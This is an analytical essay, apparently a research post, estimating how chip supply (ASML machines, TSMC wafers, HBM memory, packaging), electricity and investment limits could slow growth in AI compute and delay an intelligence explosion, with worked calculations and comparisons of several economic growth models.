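By October, ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 was no longer enough to fully meet demand, according to its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, quoted in Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September and is looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls the second 30% increase only "possible".

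ASML will raise prices from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*, so it has some reason to stress scarcity. But customers would be unlikely to discuss orders four years ahead if they expected machines to be easy to get.

### Factories and wafers

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January it announced that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

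More money cannot immediately produce more chips. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC is short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines, and must build more before it can install more machines. In March, they expected that TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for two years.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a similar outlook at a shareholder meeting in June, saying that demand would probably exceed supply for years (Rißka, *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*). TSMC used to build a new factory complex for each generation of chips and leave older factories unchanged. It is now converting some of them to N3, the process that most new AI chips use, and adding an N3 section to an existing site. Its new factories will make later generations. Wei said that TSMC had enough land in the United States for the next ten years, but that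 its American factories could not supply all its American customers.

Other chipmakers cannot fill the gap soon. Most of Samsung's factories make memory, and its new American factory will deliver its first chips in 2027. When Korean media suggested that Samsung might catch up with TSMC within ten years, TSMC's Wei replied, "Dream on". Intel has postponed much of its expansion. Tunguz, in a collection of industry statements, quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as saying in February 2026 that he saw "no relief until 2028".

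In the meantime, AI companies are taking wafers from other customers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to run N3 production above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other factories.

Some of the wafers used for smartphone chips could still go to AI. If a quarter of smartphone makers' N3 wafers in 2026 were used for AI instead, TSMC could make about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, provided that it could also get enough memory and packaging. That is less than two quarters of TPU shipments at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000.

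### Memory and packaging

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

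Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the bits of working memory the world needs in 2026. Each bit of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory, so that 9% takes roughly a quarter of the wafers. Expanding HBM production therefore quickly reduces the supply of memory for phones and computers. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it can be as profitable as HBM, which gives manufacturers less reason to switch to HBM.

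Better AI chips make this shortage worse because they carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the older H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of AI chips' component costs, up from half in early 2024.

Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, has been easier to expand. It was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest American designers of AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC raised that capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and companies such as Amkor and Intel can also do some of this work. But packaging was still in short supply in July 2026, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026).

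Each time companies relieved one shortage, another input limited the supply of AI chips. Memory replaced packaging as the main limit in 2025, and wafers became a limit too in 2026. Packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, so some steps can expand very quickly, but that does not mean lithography or factory construction can.

### Data centres

Finished chips need a building with power and cooling. A shortage of such buildings was Microsoft's bottleneck in October 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said chips might sit in storage because he had no "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings ready for use. Four months later, the head of Google's parent company, Sundar Pichai, listed power, land and supply chains among the limits on expansion.

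Builders can nevertheless move fast. Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Installation has also become faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to put new hardware to use in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

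### How compute grows faster than the number of machines

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI compute. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that it has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both fit a trend to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The seven-month figure includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the nine-month figure is a better guide to the present pace.

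Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Three factors multiply together to give the growth in new compute:

growth in new compute = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in compute per wafer

If wafer output grew by 30% a year, AI's share of wafers by 40% and compute per wafer by 37%, the gains would multiply, and new AI compute would grow 2.5-fold each year.

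AI's share of advanced logic wafers could rise quickly because it started small. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. (The 12% covers the 3- to 5-nanometre processes together, whereas AI's 60% share in 2026 is for N3 alone.) AI companies could therefore get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, while their supply of HBM and packaging could grow only with new capacity.

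If wafer output and compute per wafer grow at the rates above, a rise in AI's share can support the recent pace only until that share reaches 100%. To keep new compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the share would have to rise 1.4-fold each year, taking it from 12% in 2025 to 100% in a little over six years. If new compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the share would reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

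In practice, the rise would end sooner, because phones, ordinary computers and servers also need advanced chips. On N3, AI companies would get only 16% more wafers by raising their share from 86% to 100%. They could then move to TSMC's next process, N2, which phone makers are adopting first, and outbid other customers again, but this would only postpone the limit.

### When AI's share stops rising

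With a constant share, only more wafers and better chips remain:

1.30 × 1.37 = 1.78

New compute would then grow about 1.8-fold a year, doubling about every 14 months. This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 30% comes from ASML's planned capacity, and the 37% is a rough assumption about the growth in computing power per wafer.

Most measurements of hardware improvement are per dollar or per chip, rather than per wafer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical gain in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year, which would make the doubling time 16 months. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so performance per chip grew by nearly 60% a year. That would make the doubling time 11 months, but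 the 60% figure probably overstates the gain per wafer, because designers have also put more silicon into each chip.

Raw computing power may also understate how useful new chips are. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If this continued, the supply of AI researchers could grow considerably faster than the wafer calculation implies.

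The 30% needs a correction in the other direction, because it refers to the machines ASML makes each year, while wafer output depends on all the machines in use. For illustration, the next table assumes that chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026 and that ASML carries out both expansions.

| Year | New EUV machines | Machines in use at the end of the year | Growth in machines in use |
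|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

The number of ASML machines in use grows more slowly than yearly production of them, and its growth would approach 30% a year only if ASML kept expanding production at that rate for many years. If wafer output grew 24% a year, new compute would double in about 16 months instead of 14.

Chipmakers can also produce more with the machines they have. ASML's sales of services and upgrades for installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the company had expected. Reducing the number of layers that need EUV also helps, because a wafer passes through an EUV machine once for each of them. TSMC's improved N3 process has far fewer of these layers than the original version, so the same machines can process more wafers.

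The distinction between yearly production and the total in use also applies to compute. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the total would reach about 53 million by the end of that year. The table shows what could happen after that, ignoring retired chips.

| Yearly growth in new compute from 2027 | Growth of the stock in 2027 | Growth of the stock in 2029 | Stock at the end of 2029 compared with 2026 |
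|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as since 2024 | 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| 1.8-fold, with a constant share of wafers | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold | 8-fold |
| None | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |

A limit on chip production would therefore slow the growth of the stock gradually. Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would almost triple in three years. For research that needs ever more experiments, 8-fold growth instead of 16-fold means about one fewer doubling, or roughly a year's delay by 2029.

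Leading AI companies' compute can also grow faster than the world total for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of a combined share that starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, as it would if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled. The share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the industry's as a whole, unless they persuaded suppliers to build more. This leaves open whether AI would earn enough to pay for such an expansion.

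### Electricity and sites

AI's power needs are growing more slowly than its compute because newer chips do more calculations with the same energy. OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, rising from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its compute grew about fourfold a year. That implies compute per watt rose by about a third each year.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Pilz and colleagues report that Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Epoch AI reports that by mid-2026 the largest known site needed about 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion. A newer site has since overtaken it.

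Electricity could become the tighter limit if chip production kept up its recent pace. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improved by a third a year, power demand would grow 1.9-fold a year. It would rise from 10 gigawatts to about 235 in five years, roughly half of average US electricity use today. If compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, demand would reach about 43 gigawatts over the same period.

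A wafer shortage would therefore ease much of the strain on the electricity supply. If chipmakers got around the shortage, power might soon become the binding constraint instead. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows formally that fixed caps on power, cooling and data bandwidth can be enough to rule out runaway growth, though companies can raise such caps by building more capacity.

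Builders also need permission, and local residents often object to data centres because of the electricity, water and land they use. Some companies have cancelled projects as a result, as Microsoft did in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025. Companies can usually look for another site, so a cancellation mostly delays growth, though objections in many places at once would be harder to avoid.

Forethought expects such rules to affect where industrial expansion happens. An explosion that requires new factories as well as better software would be more likely to involve countries such as China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base and more permissive regulation.

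### Could AI and robots build factories faster?

ASML's 30% reflects how fast people and today's machines can expand production. AI could speed this up. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes how the speedup might start with AI directing human workers and continue with robot factories that build more robot factories.

The effect on compute depends on how long the whole system takes to copy itself. The next table still uses the assumptions that compute per wafer grows 37% a year and that the AI share of wafers stays constant.

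| Time to double the number of machines and factories | Yearly growth in new compute | Doubling time of new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years (30% a year) | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 2 years | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| 1 year | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
| 6 months | 5.5-fold | 5 months |

If robots could double the number of chip factories every year, new compute would grow at about its recent pace without taking more wafers from phones and computers. It would grow faster only if the doubling took less than a year. Even then, growth would stay exponential unless the robots kept getting faster at copying themselves.

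Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth. That would take 44 years at 30% growth a year, or about 17 years if production doubled every year.

An expansion led by robots would probably start slowly, because there would be few robots at first compared with the size of the existing industry. If robots could initially do 1% of the work of building chip factories and their number doubled every year, they would take almost seven years to match the present workforce. The delay would be shorter if car makers and other manufacturers switched to making robots, because they could add robots much faster than the robots could by themselves.

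Every essential part of the supply chain would also have to speed up. If robots doubled the number of cleanrooms each year but the number of ASML machines in use grew by only 30%, wafer output would grow by about 30%, and many of the new cleanrooms would stand empty. ASML depends on its own suppliers, and chip factories need many other specialised machines and materials. An industry that copied itself quickly would have to produce all of these inputs or find ways to do without them.

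Some of the work also takes practice. The first version of N3 produced too many faulty chips, and in early 2026 Micron was behind its two competitors in getting the newest type of HBM to run at the speeds Nvidia wanted. Engineers solve such problems partly by running wafers through the factory and studying the results. If a wafer takes months to process, even a very capable AI has to wait for some of these tests, though it might need fewer.

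Other delays are organisational, and AI or simply higher demand could shorten them without robots. The boom in AI compute began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025. Samsung also expanded cautiously. Chip factories are so expensive that a company can lose heavily if it builds one and demand disappears. Part of today's shortage therefore comes from decisions chipmakers made when they doubted the boom would last, rather than from the time needed to build factories and machines.

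This makes recent growth an imperfect guide to how fast the industry could grow. Customers who offer to pay for production lines, or place orders four years ahead, take on some of the suppliers' risk and give them a reason to build more. Supply could then grow faster than 30% a year by the end of the decade. This is unlikely to happen much sooner, because most of the chips made in 2027 and 2028 will come from factories that companies have already built or started building.

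## Does more capable AI raise output enough to pay for further growth?

Chipmakers will keep expanding only if their customers can keep paying. AI companies pay partly with revenue but mostly with investors' money, and both depend on how much people expect AI to earn. This creates an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI brings in more money, the money buys computing power and data, and these make AI more capable.

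### The condition for acceleration with money included

Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their software model. Acceleration then sustains itself when

software loop + training loop + research loop > 1

In the training loop, more capable AI raises income, which pays for larger training runs and more data. In the research loop, that income pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, and these produce better algorithms. The formula assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to income. If capability had no effect on income, only the software loop would remain.

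The same equations apply whether "income" means a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, and it can grow by winning business from others, so its feedback loop can be strong even if GDP hardly changes.

Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating this sum to future work, but published figures allow a rough estimate for a typical AI company. Revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year. If all the revenue growth came from better models, each point added about 7% to revenue. Since 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 points, the training loop has a strength of 0.48. If r is 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the research loop is two thirds as strong.

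| Loop | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Training | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Research | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.36 |

In the low column, only half of the revenue growth is attributed to better models, and the software loop is set to its lowest estimate. The high column is probably too high, because revenue also grows as more people hear about AI and as companies get more chips to serve them. The total could be above or below one, but in both columns the two loops that depend on money are together stronger than the software loop.

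The result for the whole economy is very different. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If the ECI rises by 45 points in that time, each point adds less than 0.02% to output, and the training loop has a strength of about 0.001. For now, AI companies can pay for growth mainly because they receive a rising share of the economy's money, and AI's effect on the size of the economy contributes almost nothing.

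### How soon spending would reach the size of the economy

That share cannot rise forever. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts US investment in data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that total capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, or about 33% a year. He expects it to roughly double in 2026, to more than $800 billion.

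The table starts from Furman's 2.5% and shows how long different growth rates could last. All other private investment in the United States is about 16% of GDP.

| Yearly growth in AI investment | Years to match all other private investment, if GDP grows 5% a year | Years to match the whole of GDP, if GDP grows 5% | Years to match the whole of GDP, if GDP grows 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, as in 2020–2025 | 8 | 16 | more than 150 |
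| 2-fold, as in 2026 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Even if the economy grew by 30% a year, AI investment could keep doubling for only about three years longer. Drawing on the whole world economy, which is roughly four times as large as that of the United States, would allow about two further doublings. Spending can grow at a constant rate indefinitely only if output eventually grows at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues call this problem "running out of GDP", after the title of a forthcoming paper by their co-author Basil Halperin.

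Even if AI revenue grows faster than investment, it may not catch up soon enough to pay for further growth. Suppose AI revenue is now a quarter of AI investment, revenue triples every year and investment doubles. Revenue catches up after 3.4 years, but by then each is about 23% of GDP. Investment would almost certainly have to slow before that.

Financing may become difficult much earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. He projects $10.3 trillion of US investment over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, this would be a larger investment boom than the canals, railways or highways. It still implies that investment growth will slow sharply, because if investment doubled every year from its 2026 level,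 the total would pass $10.3 trillion during 2029.

Compute would keep growing after that, but more slowly. If spending grew by 5% a year and a dollar bought 30% more compute each year, companies could buy 1.37 times as much compute every year. Purchases would double in a little over two years, whereas recently they have doubled in about nine months.

If investment grows more slowly, the effect on capability depends on the software loop. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which rules out a self-sustaining software loop, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of research and training compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if it fails to produce revenue, and that capability gains would then depend more on algorithms. A strong software loop could keep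 capability accelerating on a flat budget, provided research did not need ever more experiments.

### Does revenue rise fast enough?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute will keep growing exponentially only if revenue rises quickly enough with compute to justify the expense. In a 2025 essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the value of steadily increasing intelligence rises super-exponentially, and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) replies that Altman has "a clear agenda" and that his claim about value does not seem well defined.

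Altman's argument also depends on AI companies' revenue rising with the value of AI to users. If each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, revenue must also rise about tenfold with each step for investment to keep paying for itself. Value to users could rise that fast while revenue rises more slowly, because competition and falling costs push prices down.

AI may already be worth far more than its revenue suggests. The newsletter Import AI describes estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by about 2,270% in 2025, or nearly 24-fold. Sales grew much more slowly because prices fell almost as fast as output rose. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study that found that consumers' benefit from chatbots substantially exceeds what companies earn from them. Benefits that customers receive for free don't give companies money to buy more chips.

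### Narrow and broad capability

AI capability could also accelerate without raising output much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that helps find better algorithms from the broad capability that most of the economy needs. The software loop requires only the narrow kind. If AI keeps improving fastest at work that a program can check, broad capability may lag, especially where good training data is scarce.

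Suppose algorithms become 2 times as efficient in one year, 4 times in the next and 16 times in the year after that. Suppose also that a 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capability by 0.5% in the first year, 0.25% in the second and 0.125% in the third. Broad capability then rises by the same 41% every year, even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. Output would accelerate only if the effect of better algorithms on broad capability faded more slowly than this.

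AI that is good at only a few tasks can still earn a lot of money. For example, companies sell AI that writes software. But Jones and Tonetti put software at only about 2% of US output, which is less than current investment in data centres. AI companies can pay for much larger investments only if they sell to the rest of the economy or if cheaper software creates a great deal of new demand.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but consider yearly economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, but in their view this would require all of the following:

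- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce.
- Firms invest in production and find buyers for the output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

Requiring all five may be too strict. In Jones and Tonetti's model, fast enough automation could raise growth to 30% a year without explosive technology. The need for buyers is harder to avoid. The economic loop depends on them because AI companies cannot finance chips with output that nobody buys.

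Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would be very fast for a rich country. If AI investment stayed at a constant share of GDP, it would also double once in those 15 years.

### Measured effects so far

Furman estimates that the data-centre boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare actual spending with what it would have been if the 2015–2022 trend had continued. The extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US output. The accompanying stock market boom also encouraged people to spend more, and including this brings the estimated effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

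These figures measure the demand that comes from spending on AI. They leave out any productivity gain from using AI, which the economic loop depends on. The boom may also be displacing other investment. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24, and Furman notes that extra demand tends to raise interest rates when the economy is already at full employment.

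The productivity gains are small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that businesses are adopting AI quickly but that most still use it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI. AI developers, by contrast, have grown so fast that they account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

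The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported similar results. More than two thirds use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7% over the next three years.

If the executives' forecast of 0.8% more output held for the whole US economy, the gain would be worth about $270 billion a year at the end of the three years. AI companies would receive only part of that, while investment at its present level would total $2.5 trillion over the same period. Sales to consumers and foreign customers would add revenue, but the forecast gain is still far too small to justify the spending. Investors evidently expect much larger gains than these executives do.

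### Why early effects may mislead

Productivity gains may grow as firms learn how to use AI. In July 2026, Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that some firms had become less productive because they had hired many people to explore AI but had not yet worked out how to use it. He said most firms had not started using it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had already achieved substantial gains. Economists call this pattern, in which productivity dips before it rises, a J-curve. Furman expects productivity to benefit as more firms learn to use AI, even if the models stop improving. He still forecasts only a modest increase in productivity growth, from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year.

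The survey evidence is also getting old. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026, before the release of the year's most capable models. An effect that grows exponentially can look negligible until shortly before it becomes large. If AI added 0.1% to GDP this year and its contribution doubled annually, it would add 3.2% five years from now. Today's small effects are equally consistent with that path and with one where AI never adds much more than it does now.

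GDP could also be a late indicator of AI's importance. The forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could take over before economic growth accelerates. A software feedback loop inside a few companies would depend little on the wider economy, at least until those companies needed many more chips.

Early effects matter more for financing, because investors have to cover the costs until the revenue arrives. Yicai reported that the seven largest US technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value on 23 July 2026. Two of them, Alphabet and Tesla, had just reported strong revenue growth but negative free cash flow, meaning they had spent more cash than their businesses brought in. If such results make capital more expensive, AI investment could slow years before it approaches any limit set by the size of the economy.

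## How the limiting step changes the date of transformative AI

Slower investment could delay transformative AI by decades without changing the shape of AI growth. In simulations by Davidson and colleagues, automating 15% of tasks leads to a singularity after 16 years, and automating 20% leads to one after 9 years. When research inputs initially grow by only 1% a year, the singularity takes more than 200 years with 15% automation and 112 years with 20%. Growth is hyperbolic in all four cases.

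The difference comes from the starting growth rate. In the growth equation with p at 1.2, the singularity is about 7 years away if growth starts at 69% a year, 50 years if it starts at 10%, and 500 years if it starts at 1%. Davidson and colleagues model several sectors at once, so their dates do not follow this formula exactly, but a slower start still delays them. If every part of a system starts a twelfth as fast, the system goes through the same stages, but each takes 12 times as long. In the simulations, the slow start lengthens both waits by about that factor.

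The short waits therefore depend on the recent boom, because Davidson and colleagues chose starting rates that match trends in AI progress. The amount of automation also matters more when the start is slow. Raising it from 15% to 20% brings the singularity forward by 7 years in the fast case and by at least 88 years in the slow case.

### A thousandfold gain under different constraints

A fixed target makes it easier to compare constraints. Suppose that effective compute has to rise a thousandfold. On Forethought's figures, that is about one jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At a constant growth rate,

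years needed = log(1,000) / log(yearly growth factor)

If chip factories are the limit, compute grows about 1.78-fold a year, from 30% more wafers and 37% more computing power per wafer. A thousandfold rise in effective compute then takes about 12 years (ln 1,000 / ln 1.78) if algorithms don't improve. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 5.3-fold a year and the same rise takes 4.1 years.

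The table repeats this calculation for other limits. In the money row, spending grows by 5% a year and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year. In the chip-design row, chips improve but the number of wafers that factories process does not grow.

| What limits compute | Yearly growth in compute | Years needed if algorithms stop improving | Years needed if algorithms improve as fast as compute grows | Years needed if algorithms improve threefold a year |
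|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new limit (pace since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chip factories | 1.8-fold | 12 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Money | 1.37-fold | 22 | 11 | 4.9 |
| Chip design | 1.37-fold | 22 | 11 | 4.9 |
| Fixed compute (software only) | none | never | never | 6.3 |

The fourth column assumes that research depends entirely on experiments and that the returns to research (r) are 1, so doubling compute eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. The last column assumes that better software makes up for scarce chips, in which case even a complete stop in chip production delays the thousandfold gain by less than three years. If research needs ever more experiments, a shortage of money alone delays the gain by about seven years. How much a hardware limit matters therefore depends mostly on whether AI labour can replace experiments, which existing data cannot establish.

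Software could also accelerate. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, software alone takes 4.7 years instead of 6.3, a modest saving. If research became ten times faster when AI took it over, the 4.7 years would shrink to under six months. But six months is only enough for two three-month training runs, so the time each loop takes would probably become the limit instead.

A thousandfold gain from chip design alone may not be possible with today's kind of chip. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold before a new kind is needed, which would take 15 years at 37% a year. Further gains, up to a total of about a millionfold, would require new technology.

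Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as today's and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A thousandfold increase takes five years if training compute grows fourfold a year, but 22 years if it grows 1.37-fold a year, the pace in the money row.

Tasks that still need people can be a much tighter limit. Suppose AI research always needs some human work, and the number of researchers grows by 6% a year, about as fast as the research effort that has sustained US economic growth. If r is 1, algorithms eventually improve by only 6% a year too. At that rate, a thousandfold gain from software would take about 119 years.

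The timescale for the wider economy depends on the share of tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti estimate was 19% in US private business in 2023. Historically, machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. If machines took over a fifth of the remaining tasks each year, it would take 13 years. That is still about three times as long as effective compute would take to rise a thousandfold if chip factories were the limit and algorithms kept improving threefold a year. AI could therefore become far more capable well before it transformed the economy.

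### What limits growth in four models

Several models use such constraints to estimate dates or speeds. Their estimates differ widely, largely because each model leaves out some limits that are central to another.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) keeps the number of chips fixed and starts from the point when AI can do all AI research. The outcome depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, on r, and on how far software is from its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

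The growth equation shows how much the second figure depends on r. The table gives the initial speed-up needed to fit several years of normal progress into one, assuming that efficiency triples in a normal year and λ is 0.6. The first and last rows use the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range for r.

| Returns to research (r) | Initial speed-up for three years of progress | Initial speed-up for ten years of progress |
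|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19-fold | 20,000-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.6-fold | 6-fold |
| 3.6 | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |

If r is 1.2 or more, a tenfold speed-up is more than enough to produce ten years of progress. If r is 0.4, it produces about two and a half years of progress before the easy ideas run out. The calculation starts at full automation, so it estimates how fast progress would be after that point but doesn't give a calendar date.

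Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model covers the world economy. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary investment, chips and research. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks and do each more cheaply, which raises output and pays for more compute. In *GATE* (2025), growth slows when tasks complement one another, when companies try to add chips or other capital too quickly, and when research or energy use approaches its limits.

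Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports growth of 2 to 20 times the historical 3% a year during the period of automation. In the model, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. *GATE* assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task and that AI without a body can replace people in all of them, but many tasks would also need robots.

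*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses a model in which, with the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider this extremely unlikely. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

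The model's elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, which is twice the value Jones and Tonetti use but still below one, so weak links hold back output. Potlogea and Ho report that much stronger bottlenecks usually do not prevent a large acceleration. Their result fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that bottlenecks matter less when automation advances quickly, and automation in GATE advances very quickly because the planner spends so much.

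The planner's spending is the least realistic part of GATE's timeline. The planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Accounting for uncertainty and for research benefits lost to competitors lowers this only to about 15%. US investment in data centres in 2026 is about $840 billion a year. It would reach $25 trillion in 12 years if it grew by 33% a year, or in five years if it doubled every year. Replacing the planner with real investors could therefore move GATE's growth surge from the late 2020s into the 2030s, even if everything else in the model is right.

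Whitfill and colleagues model the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to that of compute, and estimate the ratio from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. They then project time horizons using OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% one at any given date, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

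As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms hardly differ between sizes. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the assumed link between compute and capability, but it does not test the assumption that matters most for the delay, which is that AI researchers cannot improve algorithms without more compute.

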